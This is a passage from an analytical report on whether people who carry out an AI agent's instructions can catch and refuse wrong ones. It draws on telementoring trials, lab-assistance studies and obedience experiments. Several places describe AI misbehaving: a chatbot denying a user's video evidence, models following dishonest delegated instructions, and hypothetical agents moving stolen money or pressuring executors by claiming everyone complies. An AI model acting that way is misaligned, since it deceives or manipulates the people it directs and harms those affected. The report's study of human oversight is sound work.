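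After 14 of the 15 remotely mentored operations, the resident agreed that the mentor's advice had changed how they did part of it. In every case they also said the advice had made the operation safer and made them more confident. They may well have been right, since each mentor had done more than 200 hernia repairs, but their answers also show how readily a partly trained person will change course on the advice of someone they trust.

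### Why the trials cannot show whether executors catch mistakes

All of these trials treated the mentor as the source of correct instructions. They therefore measured how often the executor got something wrong, and not how often the executor caught a mistake by the mentor. There are four possible combinations:

| | The executor follows the instruction | The executor refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **The instruction is right** | The step succeeds unless the executor carries it out badly | False stop |
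| **The instruction is wrong** | The mistake goes through | The executor catches the mistake |

If the mentor is always right, only the top row can occur. Every refusal is then a false stop, and the best executor does exactly as they are told. Someone who carefully judged each instruction would score no higher than someone who judged none, and might score lower because judging takes time. High scores in these trials are therefore not evidence of how much oversight the executor provided.

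Real mentors make mistakes, so the trials may have included some wrong instructions, but there would have been too few to measure how often executors caught them. If a mentor gets one instruction in 200 wrong, and 20 participants each receive 30 instructions, about three of the 600 instructions would be wrong. Even if someone spotted all three errors afterwards, three cases would be very little evidence about novices in general.

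The scoring in some of the trials could also have hidden a mentor's mistakes. In the hernia pilot, the remote mentor also judged whether the resident had done each step correctly. If the mentor misjudged the anatomy and the resident followed the instruction faithfully, the mentor might have marked the step as correct. In the study of elderly patients, the same cardiologist guided the scans, measured the images and then provided the measurements used to check them. Carruezzo and colleagues and Heinemann and colleagues both say they used a single expert for consistency. That is reasonable for judging how well the novice performed, but it makes the expert's errors harder to find.

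Other trials used more independent measures. The researchers knew whether the firefighters' model contained fluid, and the intensive care trial measured whether the simulated patient survived. A serious mistake by a mentor could have worsened those results. But the results depend on both the mentor and the executor, so they can't show whether a good outcome came from good instructions or from an executor who ignored a bad instruction.

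To measure how well people catch mistakes in the instructions they carry out, a trial would need to include wrong instructions on purpose and record how they respond. No published telementoring trial appears to have done this. A surgical experiment on obedience gave trainees a deliberately wrong instruction, but it did not involve telementoring. Planting a dangerous instruction in an operation on a patient would be unethical, but many of the existing trials used a mannequin, a cadaver or a tank of water. More likely, telementoring researchers left out wrong instructions because they want to know whether an expert can help from a distance, and a wrong instruction would spoil that data.

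### Who checks whom

Telementoring involves plenty of checking, but mostly the mentor checks the executor. The protocol for a Norwegian trial of keyhole gallbladder surgery, *Evaluating the Role of Surgical Telementoring in the Acquisition of Surgical Skills* (Butt, Trichet and colleagues, 2026), sets this out unusually clearly. The trial would compare remote mentoring with ordinary teaching in the operating room. Ten residents, five in each group, would each remove five gallbladders. The researchers expected to submit their results in January 2027.

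The remote mentor follows the operation on live video. If the resident gets into difficulty or reaches a critical point, the mentor says an agreed "stop word", and the resident pauses. The protocol then continues as follows:

1. The mentor asks the resident to identify the problem or the relevant anatomy.
2. The mentor briefly explains the reason for the next action.
3. The mentor gives the instruction.
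4. The resident repeats it, to confirm that they have understood and are ready to carry it out.
5. The resident attempts the step, and the mentor decides whether the operation can safely continue or the surgeon on site should take over.

This is a sensible way to protect a patient from an inexperienced surgeon, but it offers much less protection from a mistaken mentor. Suppose the mentor mistakes the main bile duct, which must stay intact, for the smaller duct that the resident is supposed to cut. The mentor explains why the duct has to be cut and tells the resident to cut it. The resident repeats the instruction perfectly, which confirms that they heard it but doesn't test whether it was right. They then cut where they were told, and the mentor, who still has the ducts confused, sees nothing wrong.

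The resident has the best chance to prevent this when the mentor asks them to identify the anatomy. If the resident names the duct correctly, the two will discover that they disagree. This requires the resident to know the anatomy, as these residents should, because they had to complete a course on the operation before joining the trial. Ramsingh and colleagues' undergraduates could not have named either duct, so they would have had to accept the mentor's answer.

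An experienced surgeon also stands at the operating table, holding the camera and staying out of the teaching unless the patient's safety requires them to step in. The hernia pilot had a similar arrangement. The surgeon at the table is there mainly in case the resident makes a mistake, but also has the training to recognise a mistake by the mentor and the authority to intervene. In both studies, the researchers had a second expert in the room rather than relying on the resident to keep the patient safe.

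If an AI took the mentor's place and the rest of the exchange stayed the same, the AI would watch the executor, decide when to pause, confirm that the executor understood its instruction and judge the result. This could prevent many accidents. An AI better at the task than the executor would catch slips that the executor missed, as the mentors in the airway trial did. But it would be checking its own work with the same knowledge and aims that produced the instructions. If it had misunderstood the situation, it could order a harmful step and then approve it for the same reason.

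Close supervision could also remove some of the protection that an executor's clumsiness accidentally provides. A director watching live video can notice a failed step that they might otherwise miss, and talk the executor through another attempt. The same corrections that helped first responders open an airway would help an executor complete a harmful step.

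## How often novices notice a wrong instruction

How often novices notice a wrong instruction depends largely on what they would need to notice it. They can catch some errors with their senses or with knowledge that most adults have. Other errors are visible only to someone who has training in the field or can see the whole plan, and some would get past a specialist.

### Four kinds of wrong instruction

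Suppose a tenant who has never done electrical work is replacing a ceiling lamp, and an AI agent talks her through it. She correctly switches off the circuit at the fuse box, but the agent makes four mistakes during the rest of the job.

An AI tells a novice to unscrew a lamp's old halogen bulb straight away, although the lamp has been on all evening. The bulb burns her fingers and she lets go. This is a *sensory error*, one that a person can see, hear, smell or feel. She can tell that something is wrong without knowing about wiring, but only after she has been burned.

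The agent then tells her to rinse the dust off the new fitting and connect it while it is still wet. This is a *common-sense error* because it conflicts with something most adults know. She would probably object before doing anything, since she learned as a child to keep water away from electricity.

The new lamp has a metal body, and the agent tells the tenant to leave its earth wire unconnected. This is a *technical error*, which takes training to recognise. The lamp still lights up normally, so the tenant sees nothing wrong. An electrician would know that if a live wire comes loose and touches the metal, the earth wire gives the current a safe path and makes the circuit cut out. Without the earth wire, the metal can stay live until somebody touches it.

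Finally, the agent tells her to switch the circuit back on, which is the right last step for her job. But the agent has also sent a handyman to repair a socket on the same circuit, and he is in the next room holding the bare wires. This is a *plan error*, an instruction that is fine by itself but wrong because of something elsewhere in the plan. Even a qualified electrician in the tenant's place would not notice the error unless the handyman had left a lock or a note on the fuse box.

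| Kind of error | Wrong instruction | Would the tenant notice? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Unscrew the hot bulb | Almost certainly | As it burns her |
| Common-sense | Connect the wet fitting | Very probably | Before she does it |
| Technical | Leave out the earth wire | Probably not | Perhaps when someone gets a shock |
| Plan | Switch the circuit back on | Only if someone has told her about the handyman | Otherwise, after he is hurt |

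The answers in the table are judgements about one invented job, but they show why a single figure for how often novices notice wrong instructions would mean little. A novice might catch nearly every common-sense error and almost no technical ones. The kind of error can also depend on what the novice can see. A note on the fuse box saying that someone is working on the circuit would turn the plan error into a common-sense one. The pictures of good scans that Ramsingh and colleagues gave their undergraduates similarly made a few technical errors easier to recognise without expertise.

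An AI director may not accept what a person reports, even when the person is right. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the YouTuber FatherPhi asked several chatbots to predict what would happen when he let go of one end of a pen. He then contradicted the prediction by holding the pen level with one hand on live video. ChatGPT replied that it had seen the pen "rotate exactly as expected". FatherPhi was testing the chatbots and knew what he had seen, but a tenant who reports a faint burning smell may be less sure of herself if the AI agent tells her that new lamps always smell a little.

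### Experts and novices supervising a robot

If technical errors take training to recognise, experts should be better than novices at stepping in when a machine goes wrong. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 27 people who supervised a simulated robot. Eleven were novices with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. Another 11 had moderate experience, and five had a lot.

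The robot had to explore as much as it could of four unfamiliar tunnel systems. Participants watched its camera feed and a map that grew as it moved. Once in each run, they could send it to a point of their choosing if they thought it was in difficulty. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements beforehand, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they stepped in. The researchers then continued the simulation from that point and compared how much ground the robot covered with how much it covered when left alone.

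Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot standing still or being close to a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover and tended to step in closer to when the researchers judged it to be truly stuck. Even so, one experienced operator thought afterwards that with more patience they might not have needed to step in.

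The novices stepped in early, but the robot then covered about as much ground as it did with no human involved, and some of their interventions made it do worse. Both more experienced groups did significantly better than the robot alone. In one tunnel system, novices and moderately experienced participants sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising that it would struggle there, while the experts steered it away. The novices could see on the screen that something was wrong, but often couldn't tell what it was or what to do about it.

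The robot made a subtler mistake in the third tunnel system. Late in the run, at a junction, it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Until then it had met no serious difficulty. To notice the mistake, an operator had to remember where the robot had been and work out where it still needed to go. That makes the mistake close to a plan error, although everything needed to spot it was on the screen. Only a few participants recognised and corrected it. On this map, the robot did better alone than with human help.

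Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their judgment. Nineteen participants rated their confidence in their interventions on a ten-point scale. Novices averaged 7.0 and experts 6.8. The group in between averaged only 4.2, although its interventions worked better than the novices' did.

The study included only five experts, so it gives a rough picture of how experts and novices differ. Noticing a failure was also easier than it would be for most executors, because participants had nothing to do except watch for trouble and the researchers had built a failure into every run. Without faultless runs, the study could not count false stops, so the novices' early interventions may reflect a readiness to step in more than an ability to spot errors, two things that signal detection theory separates. Most participants, especially novices, said they would rather the robot asked for help. That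 would work when the robot can detect the problem, such as being stuck against a wall, but not when it picks the wrong tunnel with high confidence.

### Eight weeks of AI advice in a laboratory

The robot's operators were supervising, whereas an executor has to notice errors in instructions while carrying them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial that came closer to the executor's situation. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site brought 153 people into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 the internet alone.

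Each participant worked alone on five molecular biology tasks, without human guidance. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers did not plant wrong instructions, but the AI models made enough mistakes to test whether people would notice them.

The participants were better placed to notice a mistake than most people carrying out an AI's instructions would be. The AI advised them rather than assigning them steps, so they chose the questions, could compare several models and could check the answers online. Before the trial, they had four hours of training in using AI, including how to deal with made-up answers. Half of them came from biological fields.

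Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result. Of the people with access, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. A group of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, respectively. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the conditions as deliberately very challenging, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps of each task.

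In one task, participants used a computer to work out which materials they needed, and the models were often wrong about this. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or to think of the right follow-up question, whereas experts can discard bad suggestions and use the good ones.

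Between the second week and the eighth, the participants with AI became less convinced that it was helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. But people can lose trust in an AI without identifying which of its instructions are wrong, and they may then reject good advice along with bad.

### How many participants put wrong advice right

At first, choosing materials seemed to be a minor obstacle. Of the 77 participants with AI, 60 requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the right ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 went on to complete the task. The main reason for failure therefore seemed to be a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

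In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND published a reanalysis that gives a different account. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the correct ones, and had then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants used a wrong combination of materials, and four more used the right materials with the wrong method.

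That leaves 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that this may explain part of the poor results that others had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill.

These counts record what plan each person ended up with, not whether they noticed a wrong instruction. Some of the 31 people with an unworkable plan may never have suspected a problem, some may have suspected one but had nothing better to try, and some may have made the mistake themselves. The 29 with a workable plan may include people who caught a wrong answer and people who were never given one.

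The counts do give a rough upper limit on the share of people who corrected wrong AI advice. If wrong advice caused all 31 unworkable plans, at most 48% of the people who received such advice had corrected it by their last attempt. The share would be that high only if the other 29 participants had all received wrong advice too and corrected it. If some of the 31 plans were unworkable for other reasons, the limit would be higher. About half of these participants were still working from an unworkable plan on their final attempt. They had up to eight weeks to find the problem, whereas someone carrying out a single errand may have a few minutes.

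To measure how often participants notice wrong advice, or act on what they notice, someone would have to find every piece of wrong advice in the transcripts and check what the participant did next. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run the trial lists finding the wrong advice among hundreds of pages as one of the practical problems that future trials will have to solve. He also points out that such trials measure the model's ability and the user's skill together, so a participant may fail because the model gave a bad answer or because the participant asked a bad question.

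### Whether novices improve a model's answers

Researchers can study detection indirectly by comparing people who use a model with the model alone. If people correct more mistakes than they introduce, they should score higher than the model does by itself. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using several sets of difficult computer-based questions.

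More often than not, novices with access to AI models did worse than the models did alone. On one set of questions, the best model alone scored 49%, while the novices scored 25%. On another set, the scores were 61% and 42%. On a third, the novices and the average model tied at 41%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That result is less impressive because a few participants had found questions from the exam posted online.

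Most of the novices with AI (83%) tried to verify its answers, so they weren't simply careless, but evidently not all who tried were able to. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so overriding the models probably hurt more than it helped on average.

Some of the gap may have causes other than novices rejecting good answers. The novices could choose between several models and didn't always use the best one, and they may have asked questions in unhelpful ways. Comparing them with whichever model turned out to be best is also a high standard. The scores measure the net effect of involving a person, not how many mistakes that person caught.

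That net effect can easily be negative. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and the person using it changes a share *s* of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers. Together they are right with probability *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, which is higher than *p* only if *c*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the model is right 60% of the time, the person must be more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely. So a person who improves a weak model's answers can make a strong model's answers worse.

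Tests give no credit to someone who suspects an answer is wrong but can't find a better one, and in that respect their scores understate the value of noticing. The tenant with the lamp doesn't have to know how to connect an earth wire. If the loose wire bothers her, she can stop and call an electrician. A test also counts every error equally, whereas an unnecessary call to an electrician does much less harm than an electric shock. An executor who is wrong more often than the director can therefore be worth having, as long as most of their mistakes are unnecessary stops that do little harm.

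### When the first sign is a bad result

A novice who cannot judge an instruction in advance often has to follow it and see what happens. That can be good enough if the step is easy to repeat, as it was for the laboratory participants, who could throw away a failed attempt and start again. But money transferred to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, and nobody can undo an electric shock. In such cases the person learns that the instruction was wrong only after the harm is done, so they have provided no oversight.

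A bad result also doesn't show which instruction caused it, or whether any of them did. Of the 60 laboratory participants who requested materials with AI help, 48 did not complete the task. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 31 of those whose plan could not work and 17 whose plan could, so failure alone didn't tell participants whether their plan was at fault. A beginner has good reason to blame their own technique, and may then repeat the wrong instruction more carefully. An expert could see the problem by reading the plan, without doing the experiment.

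Good results can mislead too. The lamp lights up whether or not the earth wire is connected, just as the AI agent that Passi and Singh described got an acceptable figure for the speed of its fruit flies by a wrong method. The danger from the lamp might be discovered years later, when the tenant has moved out and someone else is changing the bulb. The tenant would never hear about it, so she would be no more likely to spot the mistake next time. An executor who does one step and leaves may learn very little from experience, because the consequences reach other people.

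The results for the robot operators are consistent with this, even though the novices there reacted sooner than the experts. The novices reacted quickly to visible trouble but could not foresee trouble, such as a passage that would prove too narrow. Experts can wait because they have a better idea of what will happen next.

### Whether better models make detection unnecessary

All this concerns the mistakes of AI models from mid-2025, and it is largely true that newer models make fewer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial, and that they handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement is particularly useful to novices, who often don't know what information to include.

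Other failings have faded just as quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were failures of ability. In a 2023 test, for instance, ChatGPT invented 55% of the works it cited, but recent models rarely do so. Error rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will mislead someone now.

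For ordinary jobs, a more accurate AI usually prevents more harm than a more vigilant novice. Suppose an AI agent gives 1,000 instructions, 50 of them wrong, and the novice catches ten, so 40 wrong instructions are carried out. If a newer agent makes only five mistakes, the harm falls by seven-eighths even if the novice catches none of them.

Even if AI makes fewer mistakes, however, it still makes some. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked for the next step. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which the company Gamow Labs had based on what each laboratory decided. An agent's choice could differ from the laboratory's without being wrong, so 59% of the agents' advice wasn't necessarily bad. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday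 wet-lab science* likewise covers both the improvements of the company's newer model on 100 routine tasks and where models still fall short.

If developers remove the obvious mistakes first, those that remain will mostly be technical errors and plan errors, and novices might notice a smaller share of mistakes even as the total falls. The agents that Reilly and colleagues tested were good at interpreting earlier experiments but bad at choosing the next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice could not, and would probably find the agent's proposal convincing because its account of the earlier results was sound. Nobody seems to have measured whether the share of mistakes that novices notice is falling.

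Greater accuracy does not prevent instructions that are competent and harmful. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 instructions, the AI agent gives five that move stolen money because its owner is a thief. A more accurate agent would make fewer mistakes in the 1,000 but would still give these five. The account numbers are correct and the bank is open, so no failed step makes the executor suspicious. A banker's training would not help much if each payment looks normal by itself. Only common sense or a view of the whole plan could reveal the harm.

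Better models may make such instructions harder to notice. People can tell something is wrong when a weak model sends them to the wrong address or contradicts itself, but a capable model doesn't give them these signs. Because newer models give better advice, Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future laboratory trials could find AI helping novices more than it did in 2025. The advice would be just as helpful to someone with a harmful purpose.

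## Whether people refuse instructions they think are wrong

Someone who notices that an instruction is wrong may still carry it out. To measure how often that happens, researchers need a situation in which nearly everyone knows the instruction is wrong. Then anyone who carries it out probably does so despite knowing it is wrong.

### A surgeon's wrong order

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), a randomised trial with 55 medical students, comes closest to testing whether people refuse instructions they think are wrong. The researchers taught the students to burn tissue before cutting it, using a simulator for keyhole surgery. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube, and the surgeon told the student to cut without burning. Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned this instruction and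 did not cut.

The surgeon followed one of two scripts, chosen at random for each student. The encouraging script included lines such as "Your opinion is important." The discouraging one included "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise the same. Of the 28 students who heard the encouraging script, 23 (82%) refused to cut, compared with 8 of the 27 (30%) who heard the discouraging one. Because the groups were small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 92% with the encouraging script and from 16% to 48% with the discouraging one, but these ranges do not overlap.

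A few students may have forgotten the rule, so neither figure measures willingness alone. But forgetful students were about equally likely to be in either group, so most of the 52-point gap in how many students stopped the mistake must come from the few sentences the surgeon said to them.

These students had just learned the rule that the surgeon told them to break, and they could question the surgeon in person before anyone cut anything. Many people who carry out an AI's instructions lack these advantages, though a message on a phone can be less intimidating than a senior surgeon. An AI agent's messages could resemble either script, depending on how its developers and owner set it up. An owner who wants errands finished quickly might end up with something close to the discouraging script without meaning to silence anyone.

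Students also keep quiet on real wards. *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital* (Schwappach, Sendlhofer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 326 students in Austria. In the previous four weeks, 61% had kept a specific worry about patient safety to themselves at least once, and 43% had stayed silent about information that might have prevented an incident. The most common obstacle, which 69% mentioned, was that they could not predict how the other person would react. Only about a quarter of the students who received the survey answered it, so these percentages may not hold for the rest.

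The survey also described a senior doctor about to examine a surgical wound without gloves or without disinfecting his hands. Any medical student knows this is wrong. On a scale from one to seven, the students rated the risk to the patient at 4.9 on average, but their own likelihood of speaking up at 2.3.

More advanced students noticed more errors and rule violations than newer ones, but more of them had also kept a concern to themselves (68%, compared with 48%). This may be only because they had more concerns. Still, learning to recognise mistakes evidently did not make them speak up about every one they noticed.

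### Nurses who took orders by telephone

In 1966, Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses who did not know they were taking part. A man who called himself Dr Smith telephoned each nurse on night duty and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten, an unfamiliar drug whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Hospital rules did not allow telephone orders for medication, and none of the nurses had ever met him.

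According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, actually a sugar pill, before a hidden observer stopped them. About half of those 21 had not noticed the overdose. The rest had noticed it but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe.

Roughly half of the 22 nurses noticed the overdose, and of the 11 or 12 who did, apparently only one refused. If all 22 had noticed and refused at the same rate, about two would have refused instead of one. A bigger warning on the label would therefore have done little for these patients unless it also made the nurses more willing to challenge a doctor.

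A later experiment found much less obedience. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses and ordered them to give an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, and they were free to consult their colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

The comparison suggests that people refuse more readily when they know enough to be sure of their objection and can check it with someone. A nurse who knows the drug has firm grounds for doubting the order, and a colleague can confirm the doubt and share the awkwardness of acting on it. But Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. Knowing the doctor might have made the nurses trust him more, or made him easier to question. Knowing the drug may also have helped more nurses notice the overdose, which would have reduced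 the number who complied even if nurses were no more willing to refuse an order they thought was wrong.

An executor working for an AI agent is often in a situation closer to that of Hofling's nurses. The sender is a stranger, the materials may be unfamiliar, the deadline is short, and there may be nobody nearby to ask. The executor can usually call a friend, but this helps only if the friend knows more about the task.

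Working in a team doesn't always stop people from following a wrong order, either. *Simply Psychology* also describes an experiment by Delaloye and colleagues (2020) in which 48 teams of health professionals treated a simulated child in an emergency. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug treatment, and 24 teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged each other poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically.

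| Who received the wrong instruction | Who gave it | How many did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 28 medical students encouraged to speak | Surgeon in the room | 5 (18%) |
| 27 medical students told to save their questions | Surgeon in the room | 19 (70%) |
| 22 nurses with an unfamiliar drug and nobody to ask | Unknown doctor by telephone | 21 (95%) |
| 18 nurses with a familiar drug and colleagues to ask | Caller using a known doctor's name | 2 (11%) |
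| 48 emergency teams | Actor playing a senior doctor | 24 teams (50%) |

The rate at which people obey wrong instructions ranges from 11% to 95% in these results, so no single figure can be assumed to apply to people who work for AI agents.

People's predictions about whether they would refuse are an unreliable guide to what they will do. Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is loose, because most of this group were students and none had an impatient doctor on the line. But in a 2025 study summarised by Simply Psychology, 414 adults also expected far less obedience in a famous experiment than had occurred, and even less from themselves than from others. An executor who sincerely promises to refuse anything harmful may not keep that promise under pressure.

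### Objections that sound like reports

People who disagree with a director often object instead of refusing, but so gently that the director may not recognise the objection.

In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) put eight obstetric residents through a simulated emergency and interviewed them afterwards. A woman was in labour, and the baby's heart tracing showed that she needed an urgent caesarean. A senior colleague whom the residents knew played the supervising doctor and followed the researchers' script, which called for doing nothing. The residents did not know about the script, but they were qualified to see that doing nothing was dangerous.

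Some residents reported what the tracing showed and left the decision to the supervisor. Others chose and arranged the facts to lead the supervisor towards a caesarean. One of them wondered how to express concern "without saying I don't trust your clinical judgment", and another avoided phrases as explicit as "this baby might die". Some were ready to openly confront the supervisor or to start moving the patient to surgery themselves.

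The residents said they held back because they were still learning and might be wrong, the supervisor had more experience, and a reputation for being difficult could lose them a job. They also worried that an open disagreement would frighten the patient. *Young surgeons on speaking up* (Sur, Schindler and colleagues, 2016) found a similar habit in interviews with 18 surgical residents, most of whom said they phrased their concerns as questions.

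A human supervisor may hear the worry in a colleague's voice, but it is less clear whether an AI director would recognise it. If the person in the boiler room types, "This valve looks older than the one in your picture," they may be passing on a detail, asking for help or trying to say they don't want to touch it. Language models can often interpret indirect wording, but a short typed message leaves out the tone and hesitation that would help.

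Questions are just as ambiguous. When a first responder in the STAR airway trial asked the mentor, "Should I make the incision longer?", it was apparently a request for guidance, but someone who thought a longer incision would be dangerous could use the same words. An AI agent that treated every such question as an objection would stop constantly, while treating them all as requests for guidance would lead it to answer yes and continue even when the person was objecting. The agent could ask directly whether the person thinks the step is wrong, which would take one message. Researchers do not appear to have tested yet how often AI agents ask this, or how often they recognise a hinted objection without asking.

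A missed hint can be worse than silence. Some of the residents felt they had done their duty once they had passed on the information. One described backing out after failing to persuade the supervisor, thinking "now it's yours". Neither person is then still checking the step, because the executor believes the director has considered the problem and the director believes the executor had no objection.

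The residents who spoke most plainly tended to feel personally responsible for the patient. One said she was with the patient from start to finish, while the supervisor was there "as a manager". The title of a recent experiment on obedience, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, suggests a similar effect, since a teacher is more involved with the learner than someone who only tests them. An executor who performs one step and never meets the person it affects has much less reason to feel responsible.

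### Whether people obey machines as they obey experts

In a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Paul Robinette and his colleagues had a robot guide 26 people through a building. Half of them saw the robot navigate badly. Smoke then appeared, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed away from the door they had entered through. All 26 followed it. In some further runs, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

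The participants had reason to trust the robot because it seemed to be part of the building's emergency equipment. Following it was a poor choice but did not require them to hurt anybody. Later experiments tested morally wrong instructions, and people gave these less weight when they came from a machine than when they came from another person.

Those four experiments had 1,701 online participants. In the first, each participant played a personnel officer who had to propose a pay cut for an employee. A supervisor then told them to make a deeper cut because the employee was a single parent and would probably miss more work. On average, participants moved 31% of the way towards the supervisor's figure if the supervisor was a person, and 24% if it was an AI program called CompNet. In the last experiment, participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus, and they moved 40% of the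 way for a human supervisor and 29% for an AI.

People resisted the AI more than the human supervisor, but it still influenced them. They may have resisted it less because it was a machine than because it seemed to lack empathy and foresight. Participants followed the human supervisor about as little as the AI when the researchers described the human as bad at empathy and planning ahead. The instruction was also easy to recognise as wrong because it included its discriminatory reason. An AI agent could send the same figure without a reason, and an executor who thought a person had sent it would not apply any extra caution they reserve for machines.

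CompNet was a fictional calculating tool, but most people have now used chatbots that can discuss almost anything. In December 2025, *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people would obey a rule attributed to ChatGPT. Each of the 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, worth ten cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus sign, which happened after 12 seconds. Obeying the rule cost participants up to $1.20, breaking it hurt nobody, and no one enforced it.

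Participants obeyed a rule about as often when they believed ChatGPT had chosen it (64.3%) as when they believed another participant had (63.9%), even though they felt much less close to ChatGPT. The study was large enough to exclude anything more than a small difference in obedience.

Obedience depended much more on what other people would do or think. When Suri and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow ChatGPT's rule, 44% said they would if at most a fifth of others disapproved of breaking it, and 74% said they would if more than four-fifths disapproved. A person who is alone when they receive an AI agent's instructions may not know how others respond to such instructions, and the agent could tell them that everyone else complies.

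The coins experiment measured how readily people follow a pointless rule from a machine, and did not test a harmful one. The two sets of results would be compatible if people treat human and machine instructions alike when nothing moral is at stake, but give the machine somewhat less weight when it tells them to harm someone. This is only a guess, because the tasks differed in many other ways. A much better test would have a current language model talk people through a task and deliberately give them a harmful step.

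Researchers have also begun to measure obedience to AI with questionnaires. *When Humans Obey AI* proposes a scale for how far someone regards AI systems as legitimate authorities and defers to them. Such a scale may help explain differences between people. But what Hofling's nurses did differed from what others said they would do, which is a reason not to rely on the scale to predict behaviour.

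Some evidence suggests that people who carry out instructions are harder to misuse than software. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which people wrote instructions for an AI or a human to report die rolls or income for them, and could gain money by lying. The AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were far more likely than people to follow fully dishonest instructions. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often, but the result gives some support to the view that replacing a human executor with a machine can remove a safeguard, even if a weak one.

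### Automation bias, payment, hurry and small steps

People can carry out wrong instructions for at least four reasons other than obedience to authority, even when they don't feel intimidated.

*Automation bias* makes people accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when nobody has ordered them to. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call an extreme version "cognitive surrender". They gave 1,372 people puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

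In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted a chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. They were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. Most of those who followed a wrong answer probably hadn't noticed the error, so this is weak evidence about whether people refuse instructions they think are wrong. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt", which removes one cue that might prompt someone to check.

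*Payment* can make people more or less likely to refuse, depending on what earns the money. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Because the same participants got both the bonus and the feedback, either could have caused the improvement.

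An executor is usually paid for completing a step, whether or not the step was right, and may lose the fee by refusing. The fee then discourages the kind of checking that the bonus may have encouraged. But people don't need to be paid to comply, since most participants in the coins experiment gave up money to follow a rule.

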